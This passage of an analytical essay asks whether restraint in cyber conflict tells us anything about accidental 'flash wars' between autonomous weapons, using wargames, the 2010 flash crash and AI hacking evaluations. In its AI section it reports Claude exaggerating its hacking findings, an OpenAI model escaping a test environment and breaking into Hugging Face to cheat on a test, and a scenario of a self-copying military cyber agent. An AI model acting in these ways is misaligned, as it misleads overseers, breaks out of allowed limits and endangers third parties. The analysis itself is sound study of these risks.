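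China might also use the access without going to war. After a simulation in October 2026, the organisers urged Washington to prepare for attacks that disrupt civilian services and pressure Taiwan without starting an open military conflict (DiMolfetta 2026, *Recent Taiwan simulation highlights US cyberdefense gaps against China, experts warn*). Such attacks would severely test Pressure Release, because China would intend them as a substitute for war but the other side might see them as the start of one.

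### Wargames on nuclear command

Since no such crisis has happened, the best available evidence comes from war games. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) had 580 people, in 115 teams of four to six, play the cabinet of an imaginary nuclear power, "Our State". About 71 percent were American, and more than half were senior professionals. In one scenario, a neighbour of equal strength, "Other State", foments an uprising in a disputed region and sends in security forces. In a second, it invades and considers using nuclear weapons first. Each team chose its actions from a list and wrote a plan.

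The researchers varied only the security of each side's nuclear command, control and communications, the network through which leaders receive warnings and send launch orders. Some teams had an exploit, a way to hack the other side's network and probably stop the enemy from launching for a while. Some learned that the enemy had the same kind of access to their own network, which the researchers called a vulnerability. Others had both or neither.

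| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41 percent | 82 percent | 21 percent |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38 percent | 92 percent | 11 percent |
| Vulnerability only | 28 percent | Had none | None |
| Neither | 28 percent | Had none | None |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. Only 9 percent did in the second, and all of those teams had the exploit. This surprised people who expected the danger to come from frightened governments. Players who had only the vulnerability often said it made them more cautious, because they doubted their own weapons would work.

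Players' confidence in the exploit did more harm than their fear of the vulnerability. The researchers described both in nearly the same uncertain language, yet players tended to trust the exploit and play down the vulnerability. Many also thought hacking was less escalatory than bombing because it was covert. In the second scenario, about 30 percent of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans anyway. Of the 43 teams whose plans included attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces, only four relied on conventional means alone, while 19 combined hacking with other kinds of attack, such as air strikes.

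The games therefore support about half of the Escalation Inversion. Players were eager to use a cyber attack in an acute crisis, partly because it seemed mild, much as Healey and Jervis feared. But the prospect of being hacked did not panic them into firing first. The teams had no live opponent, however, so none of them experienced a launch network going down.

There are other reasons for caution. The researchers deliberately made the exploit unrealistically good to see whether even a very powerful one would matter. Only 16 percent of players described themselves as nuclear experts. Each group had about 29 teams, so the 21 percent that used nuclear weapons were only about six teams, and the gap between 21 and 11 percent means little. The contrast between teams with and without an exploit is more convincing.

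A less prominent result matters most for autonomous weapons. To protect themselves against hackers, some teams let lower-ranking commanders or machines decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. One team planned to shield its forces by bringing them "to an autonomous level". Another told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after any successful attack on the launch network, even a purely electronic one.

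Schneider (2026) later argued in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that the danger depends on how a country has built its network. If everything passes through a few central nodes, an attacker can hope to disable the whole system, which gives both sides a reason to strike early. If nuclear and conventional forces share a complicated network, a hacker who is after the conventional forces may seem to be attacking the nuclear ones. She considers attacks that make leaders distrust their own data the most dangerous. She also thinks that far too much writing on the subject guesses at what hackers can do and how leaders would react.

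### The wars in Ukraine and Iran

Doubters have a good reply. The worriers said to wait for a real crisis, and there have been several since 2022. Russia, one of the world's best-equipped cyber powers, invaded Ukraine, and Iran fought for its government's survival. Hackers did nothing close to what people had feared in either war. CSIS's *Cyber Operations during the Russo-Ukrainian War* notes that the massive opening cyber assault some had predicted, a "thunder run", never came. Western governments also did not enter the war when the attack on Viasat spilled over into their countries.

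Russia and Iran had stopped limiting themselves to quiet espionage, and their cyber attacks were still not very effective. That is serious evidence against "Pull Out the Big Guns". If a determined attacker can't do much damage in a war, the situation matters less than the worriers think.

The worriers answer that these wars did not test whether a cyber attack can turn a crisis into a war, because in both the governments had already decided to fight. The strongest cyber powers also avoided fighting each other. Russia and the United States both took care not to clash directly over Ukraine, and Iran was much weaker than its enemies. Unlike the doubters, Healey and Singh think Ukraine showed that some dampeners depend on the situation, because states do not always keep cyber operations below the level of armed conflict: "Sometimes, they just want to hurt." The Viasat attack came about an hour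 before the invasion, which also fits their expectation that cyber attacks will come early.

The doubters have the better of the argument about damage, and the worriers the better of the argument about what starts a war.

The worriers' position is weak in that they can dismiss any war without cyber escalation as too limited to count. It would be fairer to say in advance what would count against them. If two major cyber powers mobilised against each other for weeks, both with access to the other's infrastructure, and neither used it, the Escalation Inversion would look much less likely. Healey and Jervis were right in 2020 that worse crises were coming, but their prediction that cyber attacks would turn one into a war has not yet come true.

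How officials would behave is also uncertain. Schneider told The Record that wargame players react completely differently to cyber attacks than to physical ones, which supports the doubters. But in a game described in *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, Harding and Dickson found that American policymakers facing a deadly cyber attack had no coherent framework for thinking about cyber conflict. People without one may show restraint, but it would be unwise to count on it.

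### What follows for autonomous weapons

If those who think the calm is temporary are right, the cyber record mostly describes peacetime and limited wars. The flash war warning concerns two well-armed forces close together, each expecting the other to shoot. Calm in the first setting is weak evidence about the second, even if autonomous weapons resemble cyber attacks in every other way. This removes a reason for discounting the warning, but it does not show that a flash war is likely.

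The same caution applies to experience with the weapons themselves. Autonomous drones could fight for years without an exchange running out of control in wars where one side is far stronger, or where the major powers only supply the equipment. That record would be little evidence of how a clash between American and Chinese forces near Taiwan would go, since both sides could lose ships and aircraft within minutes and would have strong reasons to fire first.

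Cyber attacks could also make such a clash more automated. A commander who fears losing contact with a group of drones can give them permission in advance to keep fighting without orders. Some teams in Schneider and colleagues' study did much the same with nuclear weapons because somebody might hack their communications. Volt Typhoon gives American commanders reason to worry about their own communications.

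## The case that cyber attacks are the wrong comparison

Gartzke expected governments to hold back from a cyber Pearl Harbor because they would gain little from it. Healey and Jervis thought a frightened government might go ahead anyway. Both views concern what a government would choose, but a flash war could begin without anybody choosing it. Two governments that both want peace could each send out armed machines under rules that look sensible, and the machines could start shooting at each other. If so, decades of restraint in cyber attacks are little evidence about the danger of a flash war, and step 4 of the argument for discounting flash war warnings fails even if step 3 holds.

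### Choices and accidents

Fear of retaliation restrains people who weigh consequences, but it doesn't stop a sensor from registering a flash of sunlight as a missile launch. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, therefore treats autonomous weapons as a safety problem, much like nuclear power stations or airliners. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that accidents are "normal" in complex, tightly coupled systems, where a fault in one part spreads to others before anyone can step in. Engineers can make such accidents rarer, but with enough use one will happen.

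If each encounter between two automated patrols has a small chance *p* of going wrong, the chance that at least one of *n* encounters goes wrong is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 1 in 10,000, 10,000 encounters give a 63 percent chance of at least one accident. The risk of deliberate attack doesn't accumulate like this, because a government with good reasons not to attack one day usually has the same reasons the next. The formula assumes that encounters are independent and that nobody learns from near misses, so it probably overstates the risk for a navy that investigates its mistakes. But Scharre points out that every weapon of one type may share the same flaw, so many of them could fail at once.

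The cyber record includes accidents as well as deliberate choices. NotPetya was probably partly an accident, and no war followed. But governments had months to think about it, and no weapon was set to return fire automatically.

Deploying an autonomous weapon is also a choice, and Horowitz expects armed forces to make it carefully because they want equipment that works. But a navy that tests its own weapons for years still cannot test them against its enemy's secret software, and a flash war would come from the interaction between the two sides' systems.

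Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, warn of deliberate attacks as well as accidents. They expect swarms, large groups of drones that coordinate with each other, to make attacking more tempting because the attacker risks no soldiers, spends little and can overwhelm a defence from many directions. The cyber record has some bearing on that part of their case. For the accidental part, they and Scharre use the stock market as the comparison.

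### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010 investors were already worried about Greek government debt. By 2.30 p.m. in New York the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, had fallen about 2.5 percent, and many investors had stopped offering to buy. Offers to buy the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index, had shrunk from $6 billion in the morning to about $2.65 billion, according to the official investigation summarised in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

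At 2.32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used an algorithm set to target 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of similar size, made partly by hand, had taken the company five hours.

Some of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2.41 and 2.44. Over the same period they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, a third of the total volume. Because the fund's algorithm followed volume, this trading made it sell faster, although few new buyers had arrived. The price fell about 3 percent in those minutes. Other firms bought the cheap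 futures and sold the matching shares, which pushed down stock prices too.

Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, many of them with each other, but increased their holdings by only about 200. The price dropped another 1.7 percent in that time. Offers to buy fell to $58 million, less than 1 percent of the morning's level.

At 2.45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the E-mini trades, stopped trading in the contract for five seconds without any human decision. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trade could go through. The market then reopened with an auction, as it does at the start of each trading day. Buyers returned and the price began to rise, even though the fund's algorithm, which had triggered the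 slide, went on selling until 2.51.

Ordinary shares took longer to recover. Many firms' trading systems had shut down automatically, and their staff had to work out whether the data were wrong or some disaster had happened. With few buyers left, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 percent away from the prices at 2.40, some at one cent and others at $100,000. Figures from CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, show the consulting firm Accenture trading at one cent at 2.47:54, about two minutes after the futures had begun to climb.

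At its lowest, the Dow was down nearly 1,000 points. About $1 trillion in market value briefly disappeared, according to *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash* (2020), a review by SIFMA, the American securities industry's trade association. Most prices were back to normal soon after 3 p.m., and the exchanges cancelled the most absurd trades.

People still dispute what caused the crash. Scharre notes that in 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market through algorithms. If manipulation contributed, the crash was not purely an accident, but an enemy would have even more reason than a trader to trick someone else's machines. Kirilenko and colleagues used records of E-mini trades by account and found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices collapsed. That is not very reassuring, because it means that programs that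 had done no great harm on the previous three days took part in a crash without doing anything unusual.

### From trading to weapons

A smaller accident shows the mathematics better. In April 2011 a textbook on the genetics of flies reached a price of $23.6 million on Amazon. Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* explains that one seller's program set its price at 1.27059 times the second seller's, while the second seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the first's. Each round therefore multiplied the price by 1.27059 × 0.9983, or about 1.268. From a starting price of $100, about 52 rounds are enough to reach $23.6 million. The price rose even though the second seller undercut the first every time, because the product of the two multipliers was greater than 1. Neither seller knew the other's pricing rule.

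Opposing armed forces would know just as little about each other's rules, and they have a stronger reason for secrecy. Scharre argues that an enemy who can predict how a weapon will react can exploit it, so armies will keep their algorithms secret. That secrecy also prevents both sides from finding out how their weapons would react to each other. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, called such interactions the greatest risk of military AI and thought they would be impossible to model (EFF 2018). Altmann and Sauer add that nobody can rehearse them.

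The feedback would come from speed. Altmann and Sauer imagine two swarms close together in a severe crisis. Each has a split second to react to signs of an attack, real or false, by evading or by firing before it loses its drones. During the Cold War, officers who received a false warning of a nuclear attack had at least ten minutes, and sometimes hours, to check it. Scharre compares a person who supervises much faster machines to an inattentive driver in a self-driving car on a motorway, who has a steering wheel but is in effect a passenger.

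Finally, opposing forces have no common exchange. The five-second pause worked because every E-mini trade went through one exchange whose rules applied to everybody. Foreign Policy (2018) pointed out that battlefields lack circuit breakers, the automatic halts that stop trading when prices move too fast. Altmann and Sauer get one detail of the crash wrong when they credit circuit breakers set up by the authorities. The market-wide circuit breakers never tripped, and the pause came from the exchange's own safeguard for a single product.

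Markets also have means of recovery that wars lack. Low prices attract buyers, and an exchange can cancel a trade that went through at one cent. Military losses, such as a sunk ship, are much harder to reverse.

A better machine might recognise a false alarm. In 2016 Scharre described autonomous systems as brittle, unable to step outside their instructions. That description is dated, because AI now reasons about context much better. When an interviewer from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, raised this, Scharre answered that the question was how reliably AI would reason about context. Nobody has data on what a surprise attack looks like, so nobody can check whether a system would recognise one. Good judgement in one side's system also does not reveal what rules the other side's system follows.

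### Two patrols in a strait

In a hypothetical dispute over a strait, two countries, North and South, have each sent ten uncrewed boats armed with four missiles apiece. The two groups are 3 kilometres apart, and the missiles fly at 300 metres per second, so they would arrive in ten seconds. Officers on shore can order a halt, but they need about 20 seconds to understand what is happening.

| Time | Event | Condition that must hold |
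|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Sunlight flashes off a southern boat, and a northern boat's software classifies it as a missile launch | No second sensor corrects the mistake |
| 0.5 seconds | The northern boat fires one missile | Its rules allow it to fire first at a suspected attacker, without a person's approval |
| 1 second | Three southern boats fire six missiles | South's rules count an attack on one boat as an attack on all, and allow a larger reply |
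| 2 seconds | North's boats fire 18 missiles | North's rules also allow a larger reply |
| 10.5 seconds | The first missile hits, and the others follow within two seconds | Neither side can call its missiles back or shoot down most of the other's |
| 20 seconds | Officers on both sides realise that a battle is under way | They cannot reach the boats in time, or do not dare to stop first |
| 30 seconds | North's boats fire at a southern frigate 30 kilometres away | Their rules let them attack crewed ships outside the original clash |
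| 130 seconds | The missiles kill sailors on the frigate | The frigate's defences fail |
| Hours later | South bombs the naval base that controls the boats | South's leaders think the attack was deliberate, or feel they cannot let it pass |

A war needs all nine conditions. If each had an even chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, a misread flash would lead to war about one time in 512. If each had a 90 percent chance, it would lead to war 39 percent of the time. These figures are only illustrations, but they show the danger depends heavily on details a government could change.

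An acute crisis would also make several conditions more likely at the same time. Commanders would loosen the rules for opening fire, and leaders would be readier to believe an attack was deliberate. This kind of spiral could not develop if only North had autonomous boats, and Altmann and Sauer accept that the mechanism requires such weapons on both sides.

The last condition depends on human choice. Up to the frigate, machines escalate within rules that people wrote earlier. After that, South's leaders have time to meet, telephone North and consider the consequences of a war. They also face the incentives that have restrained governments after cyber attacks. Scharre conceded to 80,000 Hours that history has no real examples of accidental wars, and that incidents between drones would not lead to full-scale war unless leaders were looking for an excuse.

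He still worries about how such an incident affects leaders already close to war. They may not know whether the other side meant it, and the public may demand revenge for the dead. South's government would have to decide how to respond within hours, with sailors dead and its patrol mostly destroyed. No government has faced that after a cyber attack. The distinction between choice and accident is therefore strongest in the first two minutes and much weaker in the following days.

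### How fast a war can go

In the strait, the missiles took twenty times as long to arrive as the software took to decide on the first shot. The same missile would need 33 minutes to fly 600 kilometres, so deciding a few seconds sooner to launch it would hardly matter. Reloading ships, refuelling aircraft and moving troops over land also take time.

Scharre accepts these limits. In the same interview he estimated that missiles might take 20 minutes to reach their targets, an exchange of missile salvoes might last several hours, and even a lightning ground invasion would take days. AI would not change these times much, because aircraft engines improve slowly. He thought large-scale war might outpace human control only after several decades, a point that some Chinese scholars call a "battlefield singularity".

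Ammunition also limits escalation. In the strait, South answered each missile with six, and North answered each of those with three, so every full round multiplied the number of missiles by 18. At that rate, South's next reply would be 108 missiles, but its boats would have only 34 left even if none had sunk, so the exchange would run out of weapons in its second round. The flash crash had no comparable limit, because the same contracts could change hands repeatedly. A local exchange between autonomous weapons ends quickly unless commanders send more weapons or the rules bring in other forces.

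Both objections refute the idea of a whole war fought in seconds, but they are weaker against the idea of a war that *starts* in seconds. Once someone has launched a missile that cannot be recalled, a half-hour flight gives leaders time to talk but does not save the target. It also gives the enemy time to launch its own missiles before it loses them. The physical limits show that the danger is greatest where opposing forces are within a few kilometres of each other, and where the first few shots could destroy something that both governments would go to war over.

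### Pauses without an exchange

American regulators responded to the flash crash with more circuit breakers. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported that, from June 2010, a swing of 10 percent within five minutes would halt trading in a share for five minutes on every American exchange. The breakers limited sudden falls but did not end them. Scharre mentions a day in August 2015 with more than 1,000 halts. When the pandemic hit the markets in March 2020, the market-wide breakers tripped four times, and SIFMA judged that they worked. Regulators could improve these rules because market disruptions were frequent and survivable, which gave them practice.

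Armed forces can program limits into their own weapons, and Scharre thinks they will have to. In one respect, this should work better than it does in a market, because a weapon that shuts off reduces the firing. When trading firms switched off their systems in 2010, they made the crash in shares worse by removing buyers. But the side that stops firing may lose. Defense One described this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be better off if both stopped, but each fears being the only one to do so.

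The two booksellers show how much one side can achieve alone. In the strait, North could make the exchange die out by firing fewer than one missile for every six that arrived, but it could not know this ratio without knowing South's rules. A fixed limit is safer. If every northern boat needed a person's approval to fire a second missile, North's boats could fire at most ten missiles without it, whatever South did. In a real attack, though, the boats might be sunk while waiting for approval.

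*Preventing a flash war*, a proposal from the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, suggests a limit that would apply to both sides. Governments would agree on a measure of escalation, based on factors such as the number of combatants and the variety of weapons in use. A treaty would require all military AI systems to contain a circuit breaker that paused or reduced attacks when the measure rose too fast. Surveillance would continue, so commanders could still see what was happening. The proposal acknowledges that defenders might suffer short-term defeats as a result, and that an aggressor might try to stay just below the threshold.

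Altmann and Sauer had already doubted that states would agree to anything of this kind, because limits on how autonomous weapons may interact would weaken their militaries too much. Compliance would also be very hard to check, because no state would let a rival inspect its weapons' software, and a state that did could change the software back within minutes. They suggest recorders that keep a secure log of what the weapon sensed and what its operators ordered. The log would be for investigating illegal attacks, but it might also help North convince South that the first shot was a mistake, if South were willing to believe it.

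These objections are strong against a treaty but weaker against limits that each side adopts for its own safety. A navy does not need its enemy's agreement to require a second sensor, forbid attacks on crewed ships or keep its boats further away. Each of these measures would stop one of the nine conditions from being met. But they also slow a weapon down or make it less useful, so a navy that expects a war may drop them. Altmann and Sauer quote Bob Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, as saying in 2016 that the United States might have to reconsider its limits if a competitor were "more willing to delegate authority to machines".

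### Cyberspace first

Work made an exception to the American limits for things that happen faster than people can react, such as cyber and electronic warfare. Scharre expects automation to advance much sooner in cyberspace than on the battlefield. Software is built to run on computer networks, and attackers and defenders there compete at a pace closer to that of financial trading. An attack on a network also has no flight time, so the main physical objection to a flash war mostly doesn't apply. Scharre thinks a conflict in cyberspace could unfold within minutes.

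Defense One described how this might happen. Country A breaks into Country B's network to steal information, which is an ordinary act of espionage. B's automated defences trace the intrusion and attack A's computers, and A's defences do the same to B. As the attacks multiply, they cross thresholds that allow the defences to strike new networks. People who notice what is going on face the same prisoner's dilemma as in the strait.

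Cyber conflict is part of the flash war warning as well as a comparison for it. If machines will fight each other at full speed in cyberspace first, the lack of such a fight is direct evidence against the warning, not just an analogy. But this evidence is strong only if states have connected automated defences that hit back. When Defense One published its scenario in 2015, hacking back was neither American policy nor expected to become so. The best-known attacks on record were mostly carried out slowly by people, so they can't show what two automated defences would do to each other.

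Most of the damage in Defense One's scenario would be to computers, which seldom kills anyone. The fight would become far more dangerous if it reached the networks that carry warnings and orders to weapons. If North and South were also hacking each other automatically, the officers' order to stop firing might never reach the boats.

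## Has AI removed what made cyber attacks hard?

Defense One's 2015 scenario, in which two countries' networks attack each other automatically, assumed machines that can hack without human help. No machine could do that reliably then, but several AI models could by the end of 2026. This matters for the cyber Pearl Harbor warning as well as the flash war warning. If no cyber Pearl Harbor came because such an attack was too difficult, easier access to hacking skill could lead to one. That access changes much less if governments were already able to carry out such an attack and chose not to.

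People who discount flash war warnings tend to rely on both explanations. Maschmeyer's trilemma of speed, intensity and control concerns how difficult attacks are, while Gartzke argues that attackers choose to hold back because the damage would win them almost nothing. For three decades it was hard to separate the two explanations, because destructive attacks were difficult and governments also had little reason to want them. AI is now making these attacks less difficult, but it has not given governments much more reason to want them.

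### From assistant to operator

In November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers had presented the work to Claude as legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and that people stepped in for only four to six important decisions in each operation. The group got into a few of its targets. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that did not work, so people had to check the results.

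This was ordinary espionage with far less human labour. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the American consultancy Booz Allen, treats it as the point at which AI went from helping hackers to doing the hacking itself.

In April 2026 Anthropic released a model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. They were to use it to find and repair flaws in their own software. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tried it on The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. According to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a later version finished 6 times out of 10. It also became the first model to get through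 Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts.

Holding the model back gave defenders a short head start. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well within months. The institute thinks that models increasingly gain hacking skill as a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently. A company that improves its programming assistant therefore also makes it better at hacking, unless it takes steps to prevent that.

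The institute also estimates how long a task AI can handle, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* relayed that newer models had already beaten that trend.

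### Zero Energy

The AI Security Institute's hardest test so far is Zero Energy, the simulated office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber security agency, reviewed the design. Earlier test networks had contained a weak route for models to find, but the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this one had stronger defences and no deliberate way in. Two of the three OpenAI models got through the network in every run they completed. The typical times and costs come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

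| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's best run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had never seen a model do on its test networks.

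Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the conditions of the test, several of which made it easier than a real attack. The institute switched off the safeguards that normally limit the models' help with hacking. The network had automated security controls, but no staff watched for intruders or responded to them. A set-up mistake gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute intended, like an attacker who had already broken in, although the models had no login details. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer ways in.

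The lack of defenders matters most because, in Maschmeyer's account, hackers have to stay hidden until their attack works, and a test in which nobody is looking for them cannot measure whether they can. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for tests with active defenders. But the institute describes its result as "a floor, not a ceiling", since passing a test does not show the limit of what a model can do.

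Some targets were still too hard for AI. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI for security risks, describes trials on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the challenges rated Hard, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any rated Elite.

### Five months and fourteen months

The 2015 blackout in Ukraine gives a rough idea of how much time such skill could save. The Sandworm hackers spent 19 months preparing, and Zero Energy resembles only the first five, before they reached the control systems. If AI had cut those five months to one day, the hackers would still have needed about 14 months to learn how to operate the equipment, so they would have saved only about a quarter of the time. If AI had also made the rest of the work ten times faster, preparation would have taken about six weeks.

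So much depends on whether AI can help attackers with the equipment. In *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026), Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks said that hackers might once have had to obtain an industrial device or study its manuals before they could attack it. AI now saves them much of that work. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) describes tests in which Claude helped develop ways to attack the controllers that water companies use.

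The security company Frenos asked ten AI models to plan attacks on industrial systems. Three of them produced a working plan in about 90 percent of attempts, according to *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026), but three others that Frenos also considered advanced did so in only 18 to 32 percent. Frenos did not name the models, and it has an interest in alarming results because it sells security. More importantly, it gave the models information about the targets and asked only for plans.

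Attackers still need to know how a particular plant works. A controller's manual doesn't show which pump the controller runs in a given town, what happens when that pump stops, or whether a worker can restart it by hand. A local detail of this kind spoiled Sandworm's attack near Kyiv in 2016. AI can't supply these details without information about the plant, but it could quickly extract them from stolen documents, and Volt Typhoon has been collecting such documents for years. This obstacle is therefore probably lower than it was for Sandworm.

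### Control and purpose

AI has done much less to give attackers control over an attack's effects. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on a test. It found a previously unknown software flaw on the way. The hacking was impressive, but nobody had asked for it. A government that wants to disable only one power station would have to worry that its AI might attack the station's software supplier instead. That risk matters less to a government that does not mind where the damage falls, as NotPetya showed.

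The purpose of an attack has changed least. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make hostile actors faster and more efficient but probably won't change their goals. If Gartzke is right that a blackout without an invasion wins nothing, that is still true when the blackout costs $168. But governments could be tempted into smaller attacks if they took less money and time. Nineteen months of work is a lot for a six-hour blackout, but a week might seem reasonable. That would mean more attacks of the kind already on record, and more chances for one to go wrong.

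Restraint also depends on who is able to attack. Destructive attacks used to require a team that few besides governments could afford, and a government has an army, an economy and territory that a victim can strike in return. The difficulty kept people with less to lose from carrying out such attacks. Suppose every group able to carry out a cyber Pearl Harbor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so in a given year. With five such groups, the chance of at least one attack is about 0.5 percent a year, but with 500 it is 39 percent. The numbers are invented and real groups would differ, but an increase in the number of capable groups can raise the danger even if no existing government becomes less cautious.

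Some of this spread has begun. In RAND's study, whose title refers to novices, one AI model saved time and money by building on a break-in left by a different model. The AI Security Institute found in 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at hacking. By early 2026 it measured a smaller gap, though it would not predict whether open models would match the later jump to Mythos Preview. Once they do, a company can no longer control who uses that level of skill by restricting access to its own models.

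### Boil-water notices

In late July 2026, hackers attacked water systems in several American states. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) reported more than 30 targets in Minnesota alone, and TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* put the national total for the month above 100. Some utilities told customers to boil their water and switched equipment to manual operation, according to *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (Lyngaas, 2026). Water pressure changed in some towns. *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) explained that suspicion fell on groups linked to Iran, but investigators had not determined who was responsible.

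Iran-linked hackers were also accused of an attack that shut down a small British power generator for four days that month (The Irish Times, *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant*, 2026). The attack did not affect the country's wider electricity supply.

These attacks had physical effects, and AI may have helped with them. On 19 August American agencies warned that unidentified hackers were using AI-written programs against the Siemens controllers that run pumps and other machinery. Sabin noted that this type of device had played a key role in the water attacks. But according to *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026), the warning concerned reconnaissance and the development of attack tools. By early December there was no public evidence that an AI-written program had changed the pressure in any pipes or stopped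 the British generator.

Ordinary attacks have been slower to increase than many people expected. In early November, software makers were repairing flaws at record rates, but experts had not seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited them (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC did report "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI, though none used new kinds of weakness (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) forecasts AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years.

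The limited damage of 2026 does not yet show that attackers prefer restraint. The models that solved Zero Energy are new, and OpenAI's public versions have safeguards that were off when the institute tested them. There will be better evidence once hostile governments and criminals have had models this capable for a year or two. If the worst attacks still lead only to boil-water notices, difficulty was probably not the main thing holding attackers back.

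### Machines that attack and machines that defend

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, think that AI opens a path to catastrophe. By a military AI cyber agent they mean an AI system that plans and carries out cyber operations entirely by itself. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI tools can already do most stages of an attack, and the main thing missing is a system to direct them all towards a goal.
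2. Governments will want to aim such an agent at electricity, fuel and water, because a threat to civilians gives them leverage. A weaker state might also want a "cyber dead hand", which would retaliate automatically if its government were dead or cut off.
3. Competition will push them to deploy the agent before they have tested it properly.
4. If they lose control, the agent could copy itself to computers around the world and replace whatever copies defenders find.

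Dubber and Lazar see this as more dangerous than a runaway physical weapon, because software doesn't need fuel, ammunition or repairs. A robot eventually needs all three, so they liken losing control of one to an industrial accident.

Later events support the first step. In June 2025 Dubber and Lazar knew of no such agent in use and thought that independent decision-making in the final stage of an attack was the weakest link. Zero Energy and the break-in at Hugging Face have since shown models carrying out an intrusion from beginning to end. There is much less evidence for the fourth step. A large model needs powerful processors, and Dubber and Lazar admit that spreading one across distant machines would make it slower. In response to doubts about whether it could hide, they list thefts of hundreds of gigabytes that nobody noticed in time. Those thefts show that defenders miss a lot of traffic,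 but not that they would keep missing an agent that had to go on using scarce hardware.

The second step also contains a tension, because threatening a country's water supply helps extract concessions only if the attacker can call off the attack. As Lonergan pointed out about autonomous weapons, an adversary who doubts this has less reason to comply. A government that wants leverage should therefore want an agent it can recall. The dead hand is harder to dismiss, since it is meant to act when nobody is left to recall it.

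Maschmeyer, writing in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* in 2026, expects defenders to gain more from AI in the long run. He argues that AI makes attacks more efficient but not necessarily more effective. Attackers need creativity and deception, which he considers AI's weak points, while defenders need to spot patterns quickly in huge amounts of data, which AI does very well. His main example is the intrusion at Hugging Face. The model took 17,600 actions in four days, making it much faster but also much more conspicuous than a human spy would have been, and Hugging Face, with AI agents of its own, noticed it almost at once.

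He accepts that attackers will do well for a while, because many organisations adopt new defences slowly. After that, he expects large and capable organisations to become harder targets than they are now, and concludes that AI will probably not make a cyber Pearl Harbor more likely.

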